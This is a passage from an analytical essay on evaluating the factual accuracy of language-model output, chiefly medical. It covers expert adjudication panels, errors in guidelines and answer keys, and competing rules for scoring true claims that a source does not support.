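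Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, based on comparing VeriFact's agreement with the final labels to the clinicians' agreement with each other. VeriFact matched the final labels on 88.8% of the claims from the model's summaries and 92.7% of the sentences. If nearly all disagreements among the clinicians were two to one, the average clinician matched the majority on about 94% of those claims and 92% of the sentences. This comparison favors the clinicians, because their own votes helped form the majority. Still, it suggests that VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences and possibly worse on claims. All the clinicians also co-wrote the study.

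#### What the notes left out

Another likely cause of the low agreement on the doctors' summaries is that many statements in them weren't in the notes, as with the discharge summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues studied. The database contained mainly intensive-care notes and reports on scans and heart tests, while the doctors had also talked to patients and read notes from other parts of the hospital. The panel could decide that the notes didn't address a statement, but not whether it was true. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats the record as the truth, although records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied from one note to the next.

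### Consulting the literature

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, let their experts look further. They gave 50 patient records from ten Chinese hospitals to seven versions of DeepSeek and GPT models and asked them to suggest diagnoses and answer questions about the records. Two physicians from the relevant specialty rated each response without seeing each other's ratings. They read the responses in plain text and in random order, under names such as "Model A".

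When the two physicians disagreed, they searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. They then reached a consensus in discussion with a third, senior physician from the same specialty. Disagreements were fairly rare, with an average kappa of 0.88. These physicians had an easier task than the ones in the VeriFact study, so this doesn't mean they were more careful. They judged whole responses against a known diagnosis or a short discharge summary, while the VeriFact physicians had to search a patient's full set of notes for one detail.

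The literature search keeps the final label from depending only on seniority. But it took place only when the physicians disagreed. If both believed the same outdated advice, nobody would have looked it up. A study could reduce this risk by also searching the literature for a random sample of the cases on which the experts agree.

Yang and colleagues also checked the reference before using it. Two physicians reviewed each admission record, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They dropped three of the 50 records from the diagnosis test because ambiguous information could have prevented an accurate diagnosis. The physicians then reviewed the diagnoses in the remaining records and could correct any diagnosis in which both independently found the same error.

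The physicians made these corrections without seeing what happened to the patient later. The reference diagnosis is therefore the best one available at admission, which isn't always what the patient turned out to have. In one case, the reference diagnosis was a benign ovarian tumor, and a model diagnosed a teratoma, a specific type of tumor. The physicians gave it only partial credit because the evidence didn't establish the type. If surgery later revealed a teratoma, the model's diagnosis would have been correct but unsupported. Partial credit seems right for a test of diagnostic reasoning, but calling the answer partly false would be misleading.

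### Who was right, SAFE or the crowd workers?

When automated and human fact-checks disagree, people who review the disputed claims sometimes side with the automated check. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, an automated fact-checker, and compared its verdicts with existing crowd-worker labels on about 16,000 facts from model-written biographies. The verdicts matched the labels on 72% of the facts. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, using the whole internet. They judged SAFE right in 76 cases and the crowd workers right in 19.

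SAFE and the human annotators used different sources, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the program was more careful than the people, although it is often read that way. The human labels came from Min and colleagues' study of FActScore, in which annotators checked facts against Wikipedia. SAFE searched Google, and Wei and colleagues used the whole internet to decide who was right. An annotator who correctly said that Wikipedia didn't support a fact would have been counted as wrong if the fact was true. Some of the 76 cases were probably of this kind, and others were probably real mistakes by annotators. The researchers who decided the cases had also built SAFE, and a neutral panel would have been more convincing.

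Later work gives some support to both sides. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI annotators with access to tools matched the correct labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It suggests that the human annotators may have been short of time or tired. It also cites Hosking and colleagues, who found that how many errors people perceive in an answer depends partly on how assertive it sounds.

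*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes mistakes by SAFE that a person would probably have avoided. SAFE labeled one correct fact unsupported because Google's short extracts didn't clearly show it. Misleading extracts also led it to accept a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A competing program that read the search results more carefully agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did.

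### When physicians disagree with the guideline

Correctly judging whether a source supports a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is medically right. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, tested a system that recommends treatment for intensive-care patients who are struggling to breathe. It chooses between a high flow of oxygen through the nose and a machine that helps the patient breathe, usually through a mask. A statistical model suggests a treatment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checks the suggestion against two guidelines and can change it.

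Three critical-care physicians independently reviewed 20 cases. Their form asked whether the system's recommendation matched the guidelines and, separately, whether they agreed with it. The recommendation matched in 19 cases (95%), but the physicians agreed with it overall in only 13 (65%). The first question alone would have missed their disagreement with at least six recommendations that followed the guidelines.

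Some of these disagreements involved dangers the system had missed. The physicians mentioned vomiting blood, confusion and right-sided heart failure, which can make mask ventilation unsafe. Lu and colleagues had not designed the system to focus on such dangers, partly because doctors often have to assess them at the bedside. The reviewers also found clinically significant errors in three of the explanations and important omissions in six.

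A physician's disagreement doesn't prove that a recommendation was wrong, though. In several cases, either treatment would have been acceptable. The physicians also disagreed with each other, individually accepting 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations, so a study with one reviewer could have reported anything from 70% to 85%. Lu and colleagues also chose varied cases to challenge the system, including some where Claude and the statistical model disagreed, so the 65% may be too low for ordinary patients.

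#### How strong is the evidence behind a guideline?

Guidelines are more authoritative on some points than on others. European and American heart guidelines grade the evidence for each recommendation. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues counted the grades for nearly 11,000 recommendations in 76 guidelines published from 2013 to 2024 (*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, 2025).

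| Level | Evidence | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several randomized trials or one large one | 14.1% |
| B | One randomized trial or observational studies | 40.0% |
| C | Expert opinion | 46.0% |

The share of recommendations at level A was stable over the period and was 16.2% in the 2024 guidelines. In three areas, including heart rhythm disorders and valve disease, it was 3–9%. Half of the questions in Masimov and colleagues' audit came from a valve guideline, so much of what they tested probably rests on limited evidence. The level A share is even lower in some guidelines. According to *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines*, only one of the 208 recommendations in the European guideline on heart disease in pregnancy is at level A, and 89.4% are at level C.

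Guidelines often make strong recommendations without the strongest evidence. Gomes and colleagues found that 48.9% of recommendations were in the strongest class, more than three times the share supported by level A evidence. They also found that 45 of the 47 European guidelines did not report a systematic search for evidence, although the Institute of Medicine's definition of a guideline calls for a systematic review.

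A recommendation with a low grade can still be correct, since some treatments are so clearly necessary that nobody could ethically withhold them in a trial. But the grade should affect how a panel treats a claim that conflicts with the recommendation. If a claim contradicts a recommendation based on several large trials, it is very likely wrong. If it contradicts a level C recommendation, the disagreement may be between two groups of experts, and the panel's members could have equally good reasons for their view. Adjudicators should therefore record the level of evidence next to each verdict. This would take little extra work in cardiology, where the guidelines already print it.

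### Errors in the answer key

When a correct answer doesn't match the answer key, the key may be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations with known answers. A specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49.

Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers so that nobody had to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. But after the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer could be correct. The final key therefore accepts answers in all the conventions that the models used. The researchers warn that other ambiguities may remain.

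On a test with 50 questions, each error in the key can change a score by two percentage points. An evaluator who assumes that the key is always right will underestimate the best models the most. Suppose the key is wrong on two questions and a model is wrong on one other. The model's answers differ from the key three times, and two of those differences come from errors in the key. For a weaker model that gets 20 questions wrong, the same two errors would account for a much smaller share of the differences.

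Checking only the mismatches creates a bias in the other direction, because it can find errors in the key that lowered a model's score but not mistakes that the model and the key share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so shared mistakes are possible. Reviewers should also recheck some of the matching answers.

Physicists can settle such disputes by repeating the calculation, but medical experts usually can't and may have to wait years for a trial, as with the advice on peanuts. Until then, "unresolved" may be the most accurate label for a disputed medical claim, but most panels have to choose another label.

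### Cost and reporting

Good adjudication takes a lot of expert time. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on their initial labels, or about 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. That is roughly two and a half minutes per label and seven minutes per statement, not counting the time spent on three-way splits. At the same rate, three clinicians would need about 1,800 hours in total to label the roughly 14,900 claims that Masimov and colleagues' verifier accepted or flagged, so most evaluators will have to use samples.

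More time doesn't remove every disagreement. A clinician who missed a sentence can read it and correct the label, but two physicians who weigh the risks of a treatment differently may never agree. A single final label doesn't show which kind of disagreement the panel had. Chung and colleagues published the individual labels along with the final ones, so other researchers can see which verdicts were close and apply a different voting rule.

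Such detailed reporting seems to be unusual. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Ko (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' medical answers. At least 47 used five or fewer raters, and 22 of those used only one or two. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Five studies didn't define what they were rating. The most commonly reported limitation was the subjectivity of the ratings.

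According to the tables in Yang and Ko's review, 45 studies assessed whether answers were factually correct and 12 assessed whether they agreed with guidelines, but only three did both. Even those three may have combined the two in a single accuracy rating, because Yang and Ko counted a study under both headings if its definition of accuracy mentioned both. The review also didn't record how raters settled their disagreements, so it's unclear how many of the 71 studies had a procedure for doing so.

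## Should a correct but unsupported statement count as an error?

When experts agree that a statement is true and that the guideline doesn't mention it, evaluators still have to decide how to score it. Some count it as an error, some count it as a success, and some report it separately. Their choice can determine which of two systems looks better.

### Two systems, two winners

Suppose two chatbots each make 100 claims about a disease, and an evaluator checks every claim against one guideline. Experts then judge the claims that the guideline doesn't address.

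| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 80 |
| Silent, and correct | 25 | 5 |
| Silent, and incorrect | 3 | 5 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 10 |
| Score if only supported claims count | 70% | 80% |
| Score if all correct claims count | 95% | 85% |

In the last row, supported claims are assumed to be true and contradicted ones false. B scores ten points higher than A on support but ten points lower on correctness. It makes three times as many false claims (15 compared with 5).

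Without the experts, the evaluator would know only that A has between 70 and 98 correct claims and B between 80 and 90. Let p be the share of correct claims among those the sources neither support nor contradict, and suppose it is the same for both systems. A then has 70 + 28p correct claims and B has 80 + 10p, so A has more if p is above 10/18, or about 56%, but a support check doesn't measure p.

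The evaluator could also give no credit for claims the guideline doesn't address but subtract c points for each claim it contradicts. A then scores 70 − 2c and B scores 80 − 10c, so even this evaluator would prefer A if c is above 1.25.

### Yes: the task was to report the source

HALoGEN (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 10,923 prompts for nine tasks. When a task supplies a text to work from, the benchmark explicitly counts any fact that the text doesn't entail as a hallucination, even if the fact is correct. This rule applies to 1,278 news articles that models must summarize and 1,000 passages they must simplify.

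Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark is stricter. It consists of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) and an instruction to use only that document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, want models to leave out outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document. The prompt for two of their three judges included an example in which the context says that apples are red and bananas are yellow, and a response adds that bananas are cheaper than apples. The correct label is "unsupported" because the context doesn't mention prices, even though the statement is true in most American supermarkets.

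*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which keeps the same requests but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. A whole response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim or if it evades the request, for example by answering a question about the pros and cons of wind energy with the remark that it is clean but has "some challenges too". The final score is the average of the two judges' scores. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 74.2%.

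Under this rule, a system's score depends on how its unsupported claims are distributed across its answers. If A's 100 claims came from 20 answers of five claims each, A would score 70% if its 30 unsupported claims were all in six answers, and zero if every answer had at least one. B's score could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

The best argument for counting a correct but unsupported statement as an error is that it can mislead readers about the source. If a model summarizes a drug trial and adds a well-known side effect that the trial didn't report, readers will think the trial found it. Someone who asks what a contract or a patient's record contains has the same reason to want only its contents in the answer.

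But the rule treats a helpful definition and an invented statistic alike, and it can make a model repeat a dangerous error. A model summarizing the 2000 guideline on peanuts for a parent would fail if it added that experts had since reversed the advice. Defenders can reply that the user chose the restriction, and that a developer could put such a warning outside the summary and label it. This is a good defense of the rule, but a weaker one of FACTS Grounding's scoring, because a labeled warning is still a claim that the document doesn't support and could fail the whole response.

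An all-or-nothing rule also needs accurate judges. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on 320 responses with human labels. Based on the published precision and recall, we can calculate that GPT-5 rejected 115 responses, 69 of which people had labeled grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75, 42 of which people had labeled grounded. More than half of each judge's rejections were therefore false alarms, so a low score may partly reflect the judges' mistakes.

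### No: what matters is whether it is true

A reader with a medical question usually wants the right answer, even if it isn't in the document the evaluator chose. Ji and colleagues note that a true addition to a text can provide useful background, which is a reason not to count it as an error.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, applies this position. A grading model awards or deducts points according to physicians' criteria, without checking the answer against a source. The score is the total points divided by the maximum available.

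For example, the criteria for a question about metformin might award 7 points for advising a kidney test and 3 for mentioning vitamin B12, and deduct 8 for calling the drug safe at any level of kidney function. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the third scores 10 out of 10. The remark about vitamin B12 earns its points even if the reference guideline doesn't mention it.

A support score is a poor substitute for this kind of judgment, because the two were almost unrelated in Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health overviews.

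However, evaluators have no direct access to the truth. HealthBench's criteria are themselves a reference, and physicians can't anticipate everything an answer might contain. If they didn't anticipate a statement, it earns no points when true and may lose none when false. Some of A's three incorrect silent claims could easily go unpenalized. An evaluator can reduce this problem by having experts judge the claims themselves, as in the studies of adjudication, but that takes much more of the experts' time.

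A correctness score also gives a lucky guess the same credit as knowledge. This matters less when the evaluator checks many claims, because a model that guesses between two doses will be wrong about half the time, which lowers its score. But a patient who gets a single answer can't average over many guesses, and that is the main argument for requiring support.

### Give it a class of its own

An evaluator can avoid choosing between these views by separately reporting the claims that the source supports, does not address and contradicts, as Saeed and Razniewski do. A would then score 70/28/2 and B 80/10/10. Readers could see that B has more support, that A contradicts the guideline less often, and that much of A's performance depends on claims nobody has checked.

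*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compares a single model with groups of *agents*, here copies of the same model that work on a question together. In one arrangement, three agents play specialists, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them reached independently. On 200 medical exam questions, the researchers checked each claim in the systems' reasoning against the question, the answer options and a human-written explanation. When those sources didn't settle a claim, the researchers searched 346,691 passages from textbooks and a medical reference work.

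For the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the arrangement with specialists changed the two kinds of failure in opposite directions:

| | One agent | Specialists and moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by a reference | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Neither supported nor contradicted | 14.7% | 17.4% |
| Total | 20.3% | 22.3% |

The total suggests that collaboration made the model's reasoning worse, but the first row suggests that it reduced definite mistakes. Readers can see this difference only if the figures are reported separately. Both changes are small, and each system answered the questions only once, so the changes may be partly due to chance.

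Jang and colleagues call the middle row "factual fabrication" and count it as hallucination, which combines this position with the first. They argue that clinicians act on a system's reasoning as well as its conclusion, so an unsupported claim in the reasoning is harmful in itself. But the name is too strong, because the label means only that neither reference settled the claim, and the second search retrieved just 20 passages. Some of these claims may well be true.

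Critics of a separate class can point out that it doesn't produce a ranking, and that developers could exploit it. If the scoring penalizes contradictions heavily and unsupported claims not at all, a model can improve its score by making claims too obscure to check. The table above could be a mild case of this.

Expert review of a random sample would answer most of this criticism. Suppose A had made thousands of claims in the same proportions. If experts judged 100 randomly chosen silent claims, the 95% margin of error for the share that are correct would be at most about 10 percentage points. Because only 28% of A's claims are silent, this would add less than three points of uncertainty to its overall correctness. The evaluator could then publish the three rates and an estimate of correctness, and a model would gain little from making its errors in obscure claims.

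### It depends on what the user asked for

Both strict benchmarks apply their rule only where a model has a text to work from. For open questions, Ravichander and colleagues define a hallucination as a departure from established knowledge. Cheng and colleagues include FACTS Grounding in a suite that also has a test about images. In the image test, a response must cover the essential facts without contradicting the image, common knowledge or a list of facts compiled by people. It can include true details that aren't on the list without penalty. The suite's overall score averages these two tests with two others, so a true but unsupported detail can fail a response in one quarter of the score and have no effect in another.

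Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested how much the request matters by giving models the same questions and passages with two sets of instructions. In *strict mode*, the model had to answer according to the passages. In *truth mode*, it had to treat them as possibly misleading and give the correct answer. One set of questions, CounterFact, came with false passages. If a passage placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, the right answer would be "Rome" in strict mode and "Paris" in truth mode. Another set, TriviaQA, came with passages that supported the true answer.

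| Qwen3-32B | CounterFact, strict mode | CounterFact, truth mode | TriviaQA, truth mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 99.0% | 10.0% | 88.8% |
| Retrieval with Jin and colleagues' method | 99.6% | 75.4% | 84.8% |

With ordinary retrieval, the model scores almost perfectly in strict mode and very poorly in truth mode. Without any passages, it answered 84.6% of the CounterFact questions correctly, so the poor score wasn't due to a lack of knowledge. It seems to have followed the passages despite the instruction to be skeptical.

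Jin and colleagues adjusted the model's choice of each word to fit the request. Their main formula is

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × (p_context(v) / p_memory(v))^λ.

Here p_user(v) is the probability that the model's next word is v, given the original request. The other two are the probabilities of v when the model is told to follow the passage and when it is told to answer from memory. λ moves the answer toward the passage when positive and toward memory when negative. The method starts with 90% trust in the passage in strict mode and 30% in truth mode, then adjusts for how confident the model is under each instruction. It greatly improved truth mode but lowered the score on TriviaQA, where the passages were right, by four points.

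The experiment used passages that conflict with the truth, so it provides little direct evidence about passages that lack the relevant information. For those, the two requests are easier to reconcile. A good answer in strict mode would be that the passage doesn't give the information, while a good answer in truth mode would supply it from another source.

Users rarely specify a mode. Someone who pastes in a medicine leaflet and asks about drinking alcohol may want to know what the leaflet contains, whether drinking is safe, or both. An evaluator who has to guess the mode could choose the one that favors a preferred system.

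Setting the rule for each type of task before running the test would prevent that. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very few unsupported additions in summaries or in text written from data tables, but more in open conversation, where they also want to keep the user engaged. When a request is unclear, the system can, for example, say that the leaflet doesn't mention alcohol and then give general advice, marked as coming from elsewhere. The evaluator can check the first part against the leaflet and the second for truth.

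This position seems the most defensible of the four, provided the evaluator still reports separately any claims the source doesn't address. Under it, a true addition is an error if the user asked only for what the source says, but not if they wanted the best answer.

### Can a reader tell knowledge from invention?

Requiring support can be reasonable even when a user wants the truth, because an invented detail can look the same as a fact from the model's training data. Readers who can't tell them apart must either trust both or check everything, so the correct claims lose much of their value.

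*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this, which it calls *error verifiability*. A rater first judges whether a model's answer is correct without seeing the model's explanation. A second judgment takes the explanation into account. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was correct and whether the first judgment was right, and the score is the second judgment's accuracy averaged across the groups. Weighting the groups equally keeps a rater from scoring well by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Random judgments score 0.5, and perfect ones score 1.

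Three smaller models scored between 0.625 and 0.685 on two sets of factual questions, so the explanations were somewhat useful, but raters still made many mistakes. More accurate models generally scored lower, mainly because raters found their wrong answers harder to spot. Training a model to produce answers that people prefer could have the same effect. On grade-school math problems, raters reconsidered wrong answers they had misjudged without an explanation. When given an explanation, they judged 71.7% of these answers correctly before the model had this training and 60.2% after it.

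Rewriting explanations to sound less certain hardly helped, usually improving the score by less than 0.02. The models often failed to detect their own errors, so they couldn't express uncertainty in the right places. Scores on the factual questions rose by 0.026 to 0.086 when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text.

These results support the argument that readers can't rely on an explanation alone, but most of the raters were language models. In the human study, 19 undergraduates judged 40 math problems and were slightly less accurate with explanations (80.9%) than without them (83.6%). Zhu and colleagues also didn't test whether citations help. Their successful method added a second opinion, so it is better evidence for marking doubtful claims than for deleting every claim without a source.

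#### What happens when a claim is passed on

The next reader of an unsupported statement may be another program. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) passed claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through chains of five agents. Each agent had to write a short "verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence. Some chains used the same model for all five agents, and others used five different small open models.

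| After five agents | Same meaning as the original | Contradicts the original |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, text only | 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Different models, text only | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Same model, with a record of support | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| Different models, with a record of support | 95.7% | 2.1% |

In the last two rows, each claim was passed along with a record of its source, evidence, support status and the agents that had already handled it. Nobody checked whether the original claims were true. But if an agent changes a true claim's meaning or adds an invented detail, the claim may become false, and a later agent that sees only the text can't detect the change.

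The record may not be the only reason the claims survived. Agents in those chains also received the claim in a separate field and had to return it in a fixed format, which probably encouraged them to copy it. Cao and Dou didn't test the format without the information about support. The different models also always ran in the same order, and the biggest drop came at the fourth, so that model could account for much of the damage. Even so, the experiment shows that unsupported claims can survive a chain of agents almost intact, so the risk of distortion isn't a reason to delete them all at the start.

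#### Wikipedia's older answer

Wikipedia had the same problem long before chatbots did. Most of its editors are anonymous, so a reader can't judge whether the author of a sentence knows the subject. Wikipedia's verifiability policy therefore requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article, even a statement an editor is certain is true. For years, the policy summed this up as "verifiability, not truth".

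The policy requires that a source exist, but editors have to cite it only for quotations, contentious claims about living people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. An editor can write that Paris is the capital of France without a citation. If a citation is missing, another editor can delete the sentence or add the tag "citation needed". Editors must immediately remove unsourced contentious claims about living people.

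Wikipedia's policy is a strong precedent for requiring support from authors whose knowledge readers can't assess, including language models. But it doesn't justify marking a claim wrong because one chosen guideline doesn't mention it. Wikipedia accepts any reliable source, so many of A's 25 correct but unsupported claims would probably be acceptable there once someone found a source. The policy also depends on editors having time to look for sources.

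### What a system can do with the statement

A system that finds no support for a claim can search again, keep the claim and mark it as unsourced, send it to an expert, or drop it. The 28 silent claims from system A help illustrate the drawbacks of each choice.

A natural first step is to search again, because the system may have missed a source. But searching once more for each of A's silent claims would take 28 searches. In another part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues found that models made only about three to five searches per question. More searches don't guarantee better answers either. Grok 4 Fast made the most, 4.74 per question, and got 67.3% right, while Gemini 3 Pro made 3.39 and got 83.8% right. A system that keeps searching until it finds agreement may also cite a poor page that merely repeats the claim. A limit on the number of searches and a list of acceptable sources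 would reduce both problems.

Keeping the claim and marking it preserves all 25 of A's correct statements, but also its three false ones. Readers have to attend to each mark, and they may start to ignore the marks if more than a quarter of the claims have one. They may also take "no source found" to mean "probably false" and disregard good advice. The system should therefore state in the mark what it searched and which part of the claim lacks support. Making a claim vaguer until it passes the check, as the cardiology system did with most of its cross-source claims, is a poor substitute for marking it. If another program will use the answer, the mark has to stay attached to the claim.

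An expert can find out whether the claim is true, which the other options can't do reliably. At the VeriFact clinicians' rate of about two and a half minutes per label, one expert would need about 70 minutes for A's 28 claims, and a panel of three would need three and a half hours in total. Judging whether a claim is true could take longer, since those clinicians only had to search a patient's notes. This is too slow for a patient waiting for a reply, but it may be practical for a hospital that gives the same advice many times. The hospital could add the expert's verdict to its reference, so the next check of the same claim would find support.

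Dropping the claim takes the developer little effort, and only this option guarantees that the reader won't see an unsupported falsehood. It would remove 25 correct claims and three false ones for A, or about eight correct claims for every false one, and five of each for B. Kang and colleagues found that rejecting many correct facts barely affected a system's accuracy, but those facts were intermediate steps that the final answers rarely needed.

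A system loses less if it drops the claims it has good reason to doubt. In the part of the FACTS suite that tests memory, OpenAI's o3 declined to answer 1.9% of questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. GPT-5 had slightly fewer correct answers (55.7% compared with 57.0%) but far fewer wrong ones (about 31% compared with 41%). The models also differ in other ways, so declining more often doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 mini was much more cautious, declining 67.6% of the questions, and although it was right on about half of those it tried, it answered only 16.0% of the total correctly.

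The right choice depends mainly on what would happen if the claim were false. A remark that metformin can leave a metallic taste can stay in the answer, marked as unsupported. If a claim would change a dose, the system should search again and then ask an expert. If no expert is available, it should leave out the number and tell the patient to ask a pharmacist.
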